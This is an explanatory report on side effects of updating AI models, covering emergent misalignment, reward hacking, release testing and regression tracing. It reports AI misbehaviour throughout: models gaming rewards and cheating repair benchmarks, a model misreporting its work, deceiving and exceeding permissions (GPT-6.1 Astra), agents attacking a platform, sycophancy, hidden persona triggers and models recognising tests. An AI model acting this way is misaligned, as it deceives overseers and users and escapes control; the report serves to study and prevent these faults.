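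Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal signals into many features, to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning. A feature they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. This suggests that the model had already learned about malicious characters from its early training data, and that fine-tuning it on bad advice about one subject makes it behave like such a character on others.

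Reward training can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became increasingly misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and gives the model no malicious text to copy.

Developers rarely reward bad answers on purpose, but they can do so by accident if a model learns to cheat a test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that reward hacking in the kind of training it uses for its products had led to wider misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues recount that further training on human feedback left the model misaligned only in some contexts. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to exploit one scorer may learn a general strategy of satisfying scorers instead of doing the task.

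OpenAI's results were milder. Reward hacking on real coding tasks made its model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. The highest rates of misalignment come from artificial datasets containing only bad examples, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary update will do.

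Even ordinary data can have harmful side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset that Anthropic used to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills. The data also made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after release.

### What is known about image generators

No one appears to have published an equivalent experiment on an image generator. This would involve fine-tuning a generator on a narrow set of subtly harmful pictures, then checking whether it produced malicious pictures for unrelated prompts.

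The closest research is on erasures and other safeguards that fail after harmless fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that this can happen even through a commercial service that keeps the weights private. In these cases, fine-tuning brings back something the developer had suppressed. Emergent misalignment is different because the original model gave few or no such malicious answers, and the fine-tuning examples don't contain any.

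Reward training on pictures has unplanned effects too, such as extra limbs and oversaturated colours, but those are faults of quality and style. It's hard to say whether such training could also change a model's character more widely. If emergent misalignment depends on characters learned from text, a plain diffusion model may be less prone to it. But many image products use a language model to rewrite prompts, and a bad habit in the rewriter could affect the pictures. The goblin case includes one anecdote of this sort. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in ASCII art, and The Decoder thought the result looked more like a goblin.

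### Keeping a lesson narrow

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that training more gently generally isn't a good way to limit side effects when training changes the whole text model. For any two subjects, the amount of bad behaviour that spread from one to the other followed roughly the same line across models, sizes and common training settings. Settings that reduced the spread also reduced how much the model learned of the intended behaviour. Training only the last three layers was more promising, as it could preserve the learning without the unsafe spread.

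Adding good examples to the training data can make a model look safe without removing the misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned, even with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. The model had apparently learned to give misaligned answers in contexts that resembled code.

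Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless samples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 samples and still found misalignment with the Python prompt, but in only 0.41% of answers.

Inoculation prompting works by asking the model for the bad behaviour during training. A developer might put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code, then leave the line out when people use the model. Writing bad code now complies with the instruction, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it. A mathematical sketch in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) allows the effect of training to depend on whether the instruction is present later. If the full effect remains when the instruction is removed, the method can work only when the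 instruction already produces most of the bad behaviour, leaving training little to add.

Anthropic found in its own study that inoculation substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour. But a different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), warns that inoculated models still learn the unwanted trait. Its models trained on insecure code behaved well by default, but prompts such as "You are evil" easily brought out the misalignment, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

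Less obvious prompts can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 answers used an unusual format. When asked its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers restored the training instruction. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters produced substantial rates of Hitler answers.

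These experiments mostly trained models on answers written by another model. After inoculation, GPT-4.1 retained less misalignment when it had learned from its own answers, which is closer to Anthropic's reward training. In a test that used deliberately wrong trivia answers for training, the training instruction brought out misalignment in 11.6% of GPT-4.1's responses, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Learning from their own answers did not help every model.

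### Tracing and repairing a known fault

Once a developer has found a side effect, data attribution can help identify the training examples that caused it. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2, an open text model trained on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They found that the model complied about 7% of the time with harmful requests it otherwise refused if the user added an innocent condition, such as a limit of 50 words.

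They represented each training pair by the difference in the model's internal signals between the preferred and the rejected answer. For each test prompt, they calculated a similar difference between the answer the model gave after preference training and the one it gave before. If the two differences pointed the same way, the pair had probably contributed to the change. Many of the matching pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer preferred to a refusal.

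To confirm the cause, the researchers retrained the model after either removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapping their preferred and rejected answers. Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%, to 2.9%, and swapping the answers cut it by 78%, to 1.7%. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing. The researchers did not need to know the fault in advance, because they found it by grouping similar changes and inspecting the groups. But the method compares the model before and after training, so it can only find faults that already exist.

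AI systems can now do much of the repair work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one failure at a time, such as sycophancy, deception or invented facts. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small text models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

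closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.7, it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that significantly lowered scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

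The agents reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the reductions were sometimes modest. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

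In a trial closer to a commercial product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Fixing one failure can worsen another, so the researchers scored all ten together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. The best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, and its training required only about 2,400 examples.

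The trial doesn't show that the repaired model is equally good in other respects. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure, and they didn't test whether the repairs survive extensive later training. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is harder to check, both people and AI systems may miss systematic errors.

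Automated repair also needs a benchmark that measures the fault. OpenAI could filter creature words once it knew about the goblins, but an agent could not have improved a goblin score before someone created one.

### Forecasting a fault before training

Ideally, a developer would learn about side effects before paying for a training run. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could predict them from the training data. Given a text model, a dataset and a failure such as deception, the systems had to predict whether fine-tuning would increase the failure by more than harmless training normally does. The researchers determined the correct answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them multiple-choice tests.

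Leading models did poorly when asked directly. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no cases, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%, no better than guessing. The researchers then built a forecaster that got 69.7% right. In it, an AI agent reads the dataset and rates how strongly it encourages the failure and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the failure followed other training runs and how often the model already showed the failure.

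That is a real improvement, but the forecaster would still raise many false alarms, because the failure increased in only about 22% of the original test cases. If the forecaster were right 69.7% of the time for both harmful and harmless combinations, then in 100 cases it would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 78, so only about four in ten of its warnings would be correct.

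The ratings were also of uncertain use for cleaning data. When the researchers used them to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests but showed little sign of improvement in open conversation.

Another approach simulates the effect of training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average the internal signals that a dataset produces in a text model, then add this average to the model's signals as it answers test questions to see how its answers change. They tried this on innocent-looking datasets designed to give a model particular favourites. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one.

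| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom. It predicted a moderate rise for Reagan, but after training the model named him almost every time. For New York, it predicted a change in the wrong direction. These results may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried a range of strengths for the added signal and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which strength to choose.

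Checks on a model's internal signals can also warn of particular traits. *Concept Influence* (2026) cites earlier work that used signals linked to a character trait to identify fine-tuning data that would produce it. At OpenAI, the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed emerging misalignment during training before the model's sampled answers did. In both cases, researchers were checking for a trait they had already identified.

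People find these predictions difficult too. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for small datasets that look like ordinary training data but have a side effect readers wouldn't expect. It found 6,575, covering eight kinds of behaviour, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. In a test on 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading AI model was correct in 86%, although larger models weren't reliably better.

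The 86% figure is consistent with the poor direct forecasts in the study by Chen, Lee and colleagues because the tasks differ. Recognising which behaviour a dataset encourages is probably easier than judging whether the effect will be large enough to matter in a particular model. Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading data, so their collection shows that such datasets are easy to produce, but not how often developers use one by accident.

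Asking a model about its own future behaviour helps only a little. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), models correctly predicted whether training on one trait would raise or lower another 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 64% of the time. Here too, the researchers supplied the names of the traits. Before training, a developer can use such forecasts to check for known concerns such as dishonesty or sycophancy, but not for something they haven't thought to ask about, such as goblins.

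## Testing a changed model before release

Developers can't reliably use the training data to predict a change's side effects, so they have to train the changed model and then test it. They usually start with fixed prompts and automatic scores, which require few resources, and end with a trial with a small number of users.

### Fixed prompt sets

A developer can first run the old and new versions on the same prompts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), a proposal for text models, recommends keeping a "frozen" set of important tasks and past failures and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The two versions' answers can differ, but the developer checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and increased bias.

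A fixed set of test requests can only reveal faults in the kinds of request it contains, and a small set may not reveal even those reliably. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), people compared how much models varied their pictures of subjects such as apples and buildings. Cutting the set to 74 subjects changed none of the results. Below 74, fewer differences between models were statistically significant, and the results began to change.

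How the developer treats refusals also matters. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compares models on 48 prompts and leaves out those that a provider's moderation system declined. This is reasonable for comparing pictures, but a developer who tested an update this way would not notice if the new version wrongly refused more requests.

### Broken prompts and rare faults

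Suppose a developer tests two versions on 1,000 prompts and gets these results:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 740 | 60 |
| Old version fails | 90 | 110 |

The old version succeeds on 800 prompts and the new one on 830. Of the 150 prompts whose result changed, 90 went from failure to success and 60 from success to failure. If the versions were equally good, about 75 would have gone each way, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the average gain is unlikely to be luck. But 7.5% of the prompts that used to work now fail.

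Researchers calculate this negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studied programs that label pictures, divides the broken cases by all the test cases, giving 6% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, giving 7.5%.

In an image generator, differences in starting noise can be mistaken for negative flips. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on every prompt. If the developer runs it twice on the same 1,000 prompts with fresh noise each time, about 160 prompts will work the first time and fail the second, even though the model hasn't changed. To find real negative flips, the developer has to generate many pictures for each prompt with both the old and new models and compare their success rates.

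Rare faults also require many samples. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 pictures, the chance of seeing it at least once in n pictures is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a fault appears in one of every 1,000 pictures, a developer who tests about 3,000 pictures has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 pictures the chance is only 63%, and with 48 it is below 5%. Showing that an update has made the fault more common takes far more pictures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 23,500 pictures from each version. Even at one in 1,000, the fault would appear in 4 million of the 4 billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's products.

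### Automatic scores and human judgement

People can't inspect 47,000 pictures for every small update, so developers use programs to score them. Many of these programs are poor at detecting faults such as extra limbs, as the tests of reward models showed. They can also get the average score right while scoring individual pictures wrongly.

*ImagenWorld* (2026) compares scores that people and a vision-language model gave to generated pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1. For pictures that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 made from text prompts, people gave an average of 0.91 and the vision-language model gave 0.92. But the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.39, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For Qwen-Image, the averages were 0.87 and 0.86, and the correlation was 0.76. GPT-Image-1's correlation may be lower partly because its scores were close together, which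 makes them harder to rank consistently. Even so, a developer could trust the vision-language model's average and still not know which pictures had got worse.

Blind side-by-side comparisons by people, such as Arena's, capture qualities that are hard to measure automatically, but each choice counts the same, however serious the difference. If a new version wins 60 comparisons because its lighting is slightly nicer and loses 40 because it misspells a sign, it wins overall. Comparing outputs in pairs also doesn't reveal a loss of variety, which is why the study of apples and buildings included a direct question about it.

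Before each new ChatGPT model launches, experienced model designers at OpenAI who know the company's guidelines for model behaviour spend considerable time using it freely, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Expert testers can notice problems that no benchmark measures. But they may overlook a fault if they are concentrating on something else, and it's hard to weigh their impressions against a good benchmark score.

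Safety tests try to provoke known harms, so developers can't write them for harms nobody has thought of. In its 2025 account, OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block an update mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also tested answers about suicide and health. It used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a much wider range, including whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, and includes tests by outside organisations.

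The last step is an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old. The developer compares the two groups' ratings, preferences and product usage. The main advantage over a fixed prompt set is that the requests are real. However, a small trial will miss rare faults, and users can't report errors they don't notice and may like something that is bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

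OpenAI had most of these tests in place when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, one of a series of updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI often tests many minor training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. With this update, OpenAI aimed to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

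One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the reward probably made the model more sycophantic. The company also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

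The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Its research on related problems, such as users becoming emotionally reliant on the model, was not yet part of the release process.

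The test results were good, but the testers had doubts. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The consequences could be serious. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT applauded acute psychotic episodes.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it used some of the same information as the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the results it compares in A/B tests, and it had just trained the model to get better ratings. If flattery gets more thumbs-up ratings, a flattering model will do well in both training and the A/B test.

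OpenAI tested the changes both individually and together, but it missed the problem because it had no measure of sycophancy. It did not publish its test scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was or how easily a suitable test would have detected it.

OpenAI promised to treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It warned that its tests would never catch every problem.

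### The Bing Image Creator update

Microsoft had made a similar mistake with an image generator four months earlier. On 18 December 2024, it announced that Bing Image Creator would move from PR13, a version of OpenAI's DALL·E 3, to a newer version, PR16. The company said PR16 would be "twice as fast as before and with higher quality" (Tarantola, *Microsoft nixes its Dall-E upgrade after image quality complaints*).

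Many users thought the pictures had got worse. According to Windows Latest's *Bing Image Creator DALL-E 3 PR16* (2025), they complained that the images looked "plasticky", and one pointed to floating, blurry text. The outlet also reported that people in the images looked unrealistic and that the model imitated artistic styles and photographic techniques less well than before. It said the service now blocked many words in requests for anime pictures, including words related to Black people and women.

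Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, said that the company's internal tests had found PR16 "a bit better on average". He said the problems had never shown up in those tests, according to Data Phoenix's *Microsoft reverses changes to Bing Image Creator amid user backlash*. Microsoft was able to reproduce some of the problems after users reported them. This suggests that the tests missed them because they used the wrong prompts or measures, rather than because the faults were too rare to find.

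Microsoft decided to return to PR13 until it could fix the problems. In the January statement quoted in Goodwin's *Microsoft reverts Bing Image Creator update amid complaints*, Ribas said the rollback had begun more than a week earlier and would take another two to three weeks. At the time of the statement, all paying Pro users were back on the old version, but only about a quarter of requests using "boosts" (credits for faster generation) were.

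Microsoft's test result and the complaints could both be accurate. A model can improve on average and still become much less useful to someone who makes only anime portraits or posters with text. But we can't check this explanation, because Microsoft published neither its benchmark nor a count of the prompts that got worse. The complaints are also a biased sample, because satisfied users have less reason to post. Tarantola seemed unconvinced that the images in one before-and-after pair shared by users differed enough to justify the outrage.

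It's also unclear how much of the problem PR16 itself caused. Windows Latest thought the model was a likelier cause than Microsoft's implementation. But Ribas said that ChatGPT had already been using PR16, and Windows Central's *Microsoft backtracks DALL-E 3 AI's 'PR16' upgrade after backlash* quotes a Bing user who had switched to ChatGPT because Bing's pictures were now "terrible". That user apparently preferred the same model in a different product. One comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that Bing's prompt rewriting, filters or settings may have contributed. Developers therefore need to test a model in each product that will use it, even if it already works well in another.

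### Training the new version to keep what worked

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) points out that a neural network doesn't divide into functions that engineers can test one at a time, as they can in ordinary software. It adds that the process of dealing with regressions is often so long and painful that it overshadows the new model's benefits.

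*Positive-Congruent Training* adds a penalty when a new image classifier moves away from the old one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains how it works. For each training picture, the program compares the scores that the two classifiers give to the possible labels:

penalty = (α + β · c) · (distance between the new and old scores)²

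Here c is 1 if the old classifier labelled the picture correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for the same difference is six times as large on a picture that the old classifier got right. This method reduces negative flips, but it wasn't designed to preserve resistance to deliberately altered pictures, so an update could keep the old version's correct labels and still become easier to fool.

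Combining several new models also reduces negative flips. According to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), averaging the models' weights works as well as combining their predictions, and the averaged model takes no more computation to run than one of the original models.

The problem also affects text models. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned old and new versions of several open models on the same tasks and compared their answers. The table shows negative flips as a share of all questions on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. The last two columns show the effect of the paper's remedy, also called MUSCLE.

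| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | New accuracy with MUSCLE | Negative flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 79.5% | 6.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% | 71.5% | 10.5% | 78.1% | 6.4% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 32.4% | 69.8% | 2.5% | 69.9% | 2.3% |

Llama's accuracy barely changed, but the new version got more than one question in ten wrong that the old version had got right, and gained about as many correct answers elsewhere. These new errors, called negative flips, were generally more common when the new version was only slightly better than the old one, as it often is in a routine update.

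MUSCLE trains the new model further on the same task. Where the model predicts the next word fragment correctly, it learns to match the ordinary new version, and where it's wrong, it learns to match the old version. This cut Llama's negative flips, the cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, by about 40%. Higher overall accuracy could explain part of that drop, but total wrong answers fell by only about 24%, so the method seems to protect old successes in particular.

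MUSCLE works less well when the old model is weak. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems in a school mathematics test, and training its successor to stay compatible lowered the successor's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%. The researchers also warn that the method might pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test this.

The number of negative flips also depends on what counts as a failure. When Echterhoff and colleagues tested conversation summaries, they counted any fall in a word-overlap score as a failure. By this measure, 49% of summaries got worse in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, even though the average score rose slightly. A developer who counted every small fall in a picture's score would likewise include many that would not matter to users.

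If a developer could predict which requests an update will break, it could send those requests to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested such predictions on six updates of open text models. On a multiple-choice test, low confidence in the new model's answer predicted breakage well when they already knew the old answer was correct. In the five main updates, a broken answer had lower confidence than an unbroken one 82–85% of the time. Without that knowledge, which a developer usually lacks for live requests, the figure was 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other signals worked better for harder mathematics and code, but none was best across all tasks and updates.

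They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This helps only if it restores more answers than it spoils, because the old model fails on some requests that the new one handles. Of the three combinations of update and test they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. That gain came from a small coding test, and they chose the warning signal after seeing the results.

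No one appears to have published a method for reducing negative flips in image generators. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) describes three lines of compatibility research: merging the weights of different versions, keeping their internal representations comparable, and preserving a classifier's correct decisions. The paper itself is about image search, where an update can mean that the picture users expect no longer ranks first.

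The closest work on image generators is *X-Adapter* (2023), which makes add-ons trained for an old diffusion model work with an upgraded one. A user can keep an add-on for a particular style, but the method isn't designed to ensure that the new model draws well whatever the old one did. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) measures how safety and bias changed across three versions of Stable Diffusion, but it doesn't offer a training method for preventing such changes.

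Flips are harder to define for image generators than for classifiers, because a prompt has no single correct picture. A picture can have the right objects but a distorted hand, or a better face but the wrong number of chairs. *FlipGuard* (2024) tries to prevent flips during preference training of text models and faces a similar problem, because the quality of a model's text is hard to judge during training. To identify flips in an image generator, developers would need a dependable way to decide whether a picture is good enough.

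### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that tests stopped

OpenAI's tests prevented the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had planned to introduce it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without asking. However, it was less likely to become "lazy" when a task was difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These changes may be connected, because a model rewarded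 in training for persisting with hard tasks may also persist when it should stop and ask. OpenAI has not published evidence that this was the cause.

Earlier that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would go beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

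But a perfect score on one test doesn't prove that a model always respects its limits. Mint reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks insert malicious code into software that other people rely on.

Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to block launches over bad behaviour. This time, testers had also identified specific faults, which are harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is off. But better tests may explain only part of the decision, because OpenAI was also under more pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes an upcoming Senate hearing on rogue AI agents and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from releasing new models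 without outside safety checks.

OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report for the new model and its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to talk into breaking their rules, and changed what they refuse in high-risk areas.

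OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a known regression in how it reports its work, even though it had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for poor reporting. The fault may have been much milder in the new model, but the published accounts don't include comparable rates for the two, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had accepted a lower standard.

### Whether better tests can replace understanding

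Developers can test for a fault without understanding what causes it. OpenAI couldn't calculate how much sycophancy a new combination of rewards would produce, but it could measure how sycophantic the resulting model was. Adding a test after each incident should make the same fault less likely to reach users.

But past incidents are a poor guide to new kinds of fault, as the goblins showed. Even very large tests can miss a fault that depends on an unusual request, because the figure of 3,000 samples assumes that test requests trigger the fault as often as real ones do. For example, GPT-4o showed misalignment mainly when told to format its answers as Python, so testing it on more ordinary questions would have done little to reveal the problem.

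More tests also produce more false alarms. If an unchanged model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests by luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Developers then have to decide which failures to ignore. Good scores can also mislead them. If they train many candidates and release the one that scores best, some of its lead will probably be luck.

Text models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to the safety report quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better during tests, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with users. More realistic tests may help. For example, the GPT-6 Astra system card includes a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated deployment with requests from OpenAI's internal use of Codex.

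The developer of an image generator could similarly run a sample of recent user prompts through the old and new versions and have people inspect the prompts whose pictures changed most. This would cover requests that testers hadn't thought of, and might have revealed some of Bing's problems before launch. The people inspecting the pictures would still have to recognise the faults.

Even a partial understanding of training makes tests more useful, though tests can't fully replace that understanding. OpenAI knew that training for its GPT-4o update rewarded user approval, and flattery is an obvious way to win it. Before training on a new reward, a developer can list the undesirable ways a model might earn it and write a test for each.

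## Tracing a regression after release and reversing it

When a regression gets past the tests, users are often the first to notice it. They describe a symptom, such as blurred pictures or careless answers, which can have at least four causes: new weights, changed instructions, a fault in the serving layer, or users who now expect more. Each cause needs a different response, so the developer has to identify it first.

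Early public notices may not help much. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on its status page on 27 October, initially didn't specify whether the text model's answers were worse, slower or no longer arriving.

### Narrowing down the cause

The tester first confirms that something changed. They rerun saved prompts with the same settings and reference pictures, make many new pictures for each prompt, and compare them with saved old ones. Without the old pictures, the tester would have to compare from memory.

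If the pictures have changed, the tester varies one thing at a time, such as the model version, the quality setting or the access route (the app, website or developer interface). Some providers offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model that customers can request by name. Testers can use these to compare old and new weights directly.

| Cause | Typical result |
|---|---|
| New weights | The new version differs from the old snapshot on every route |
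| Changed instructions | The app's results change, but the same model without those instructions behaves as before |
| Serving fault | The same version works on one route, server or setting and fails on another |
| Changed expectations | Saved prompts still give the same range of pictures |

These results can suggest a cause but don't prove it. A provider may send new weights to one route before another, which would look like a serving fault. The saved prompts may also leave out the kind of request that broke. A developer can check its record of recent changes and undo them one by one, but a customer usually can't.

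Customers can at least check whether their own software caused a regression by trying the model elsewhere. In *Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that 4K pictures had lost detail in May. The customer saw the same fault in their own app, in Vertex (Google's cloud platform) and on another company's website, so the app was an unlikely cause.

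### Google's blurred pictures in June 2026

On 18 and 19 June 2026, two of Google's image models, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, returned blurred pictures when customers asked for 2K or 4K resolution, roughly 2,000 or 4,000 pixels a side. Google doesn't appear to have published a full account, but the forum post *Possible residual image quality degradation after June 18-19 incident* (2026) contains a customer's report of Google's notice. According to this customer, the fault lasted nearly 15 and a half hours, from 2:22 pm Pacific time on 18 June until 5:47 am the next day, and Google attributed it to a configuration error.

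APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, copied a shorter notice from Google's status page in *Google’s official status page confirms the Nano Banana 2K/4K issue* (2026). The post confirms which models and resolutions had problems, but the notice gave no cause. It listed the detection time as 15:54, without a time zone. If this was China time, which APIYI uses for its own posts, Google detected the fault about ten and a half hours after it began.

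Forum posts from the incident are only user reports, but together they suggest that the fault was in a late processing step for large pictures on one of Google's routes to the model. In *2K and 4K quality Image Generation Failure in Google AI Studio* (2026), users reported that the preview picture was correct while the final 2K or 4K file was blank or corrupted. In *Nano Banana Pro & 3.1 Flash (preview) returning blurry/low-res output* (2026), the original poster reported that an older Google model still worked. In *Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 Broken Output*, another user reported the fault on the Gemini developer interface but not on Vertex.

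APIYI used the difference between routes to restore its service, moving its requests to Vertex with a limit of about 100 a minute. APIYI's *Nano Banana 2K / 4K working again* (2026) announced the move at 17:54 China time, almost three hours before the incident ended. Comparing routes had shown roughly where the fault was, but not what caused it. APIYI blamed a problem with Google's computing resources, while the customer's account of Google's notice gives a configuration error.

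Vertex isn't always safer, however. The loss of detail in May appeared there, and the user who posted *Low image quality in Nano Banana Pro 2 on Vertex AI Studio* got better pictures on other platforms.

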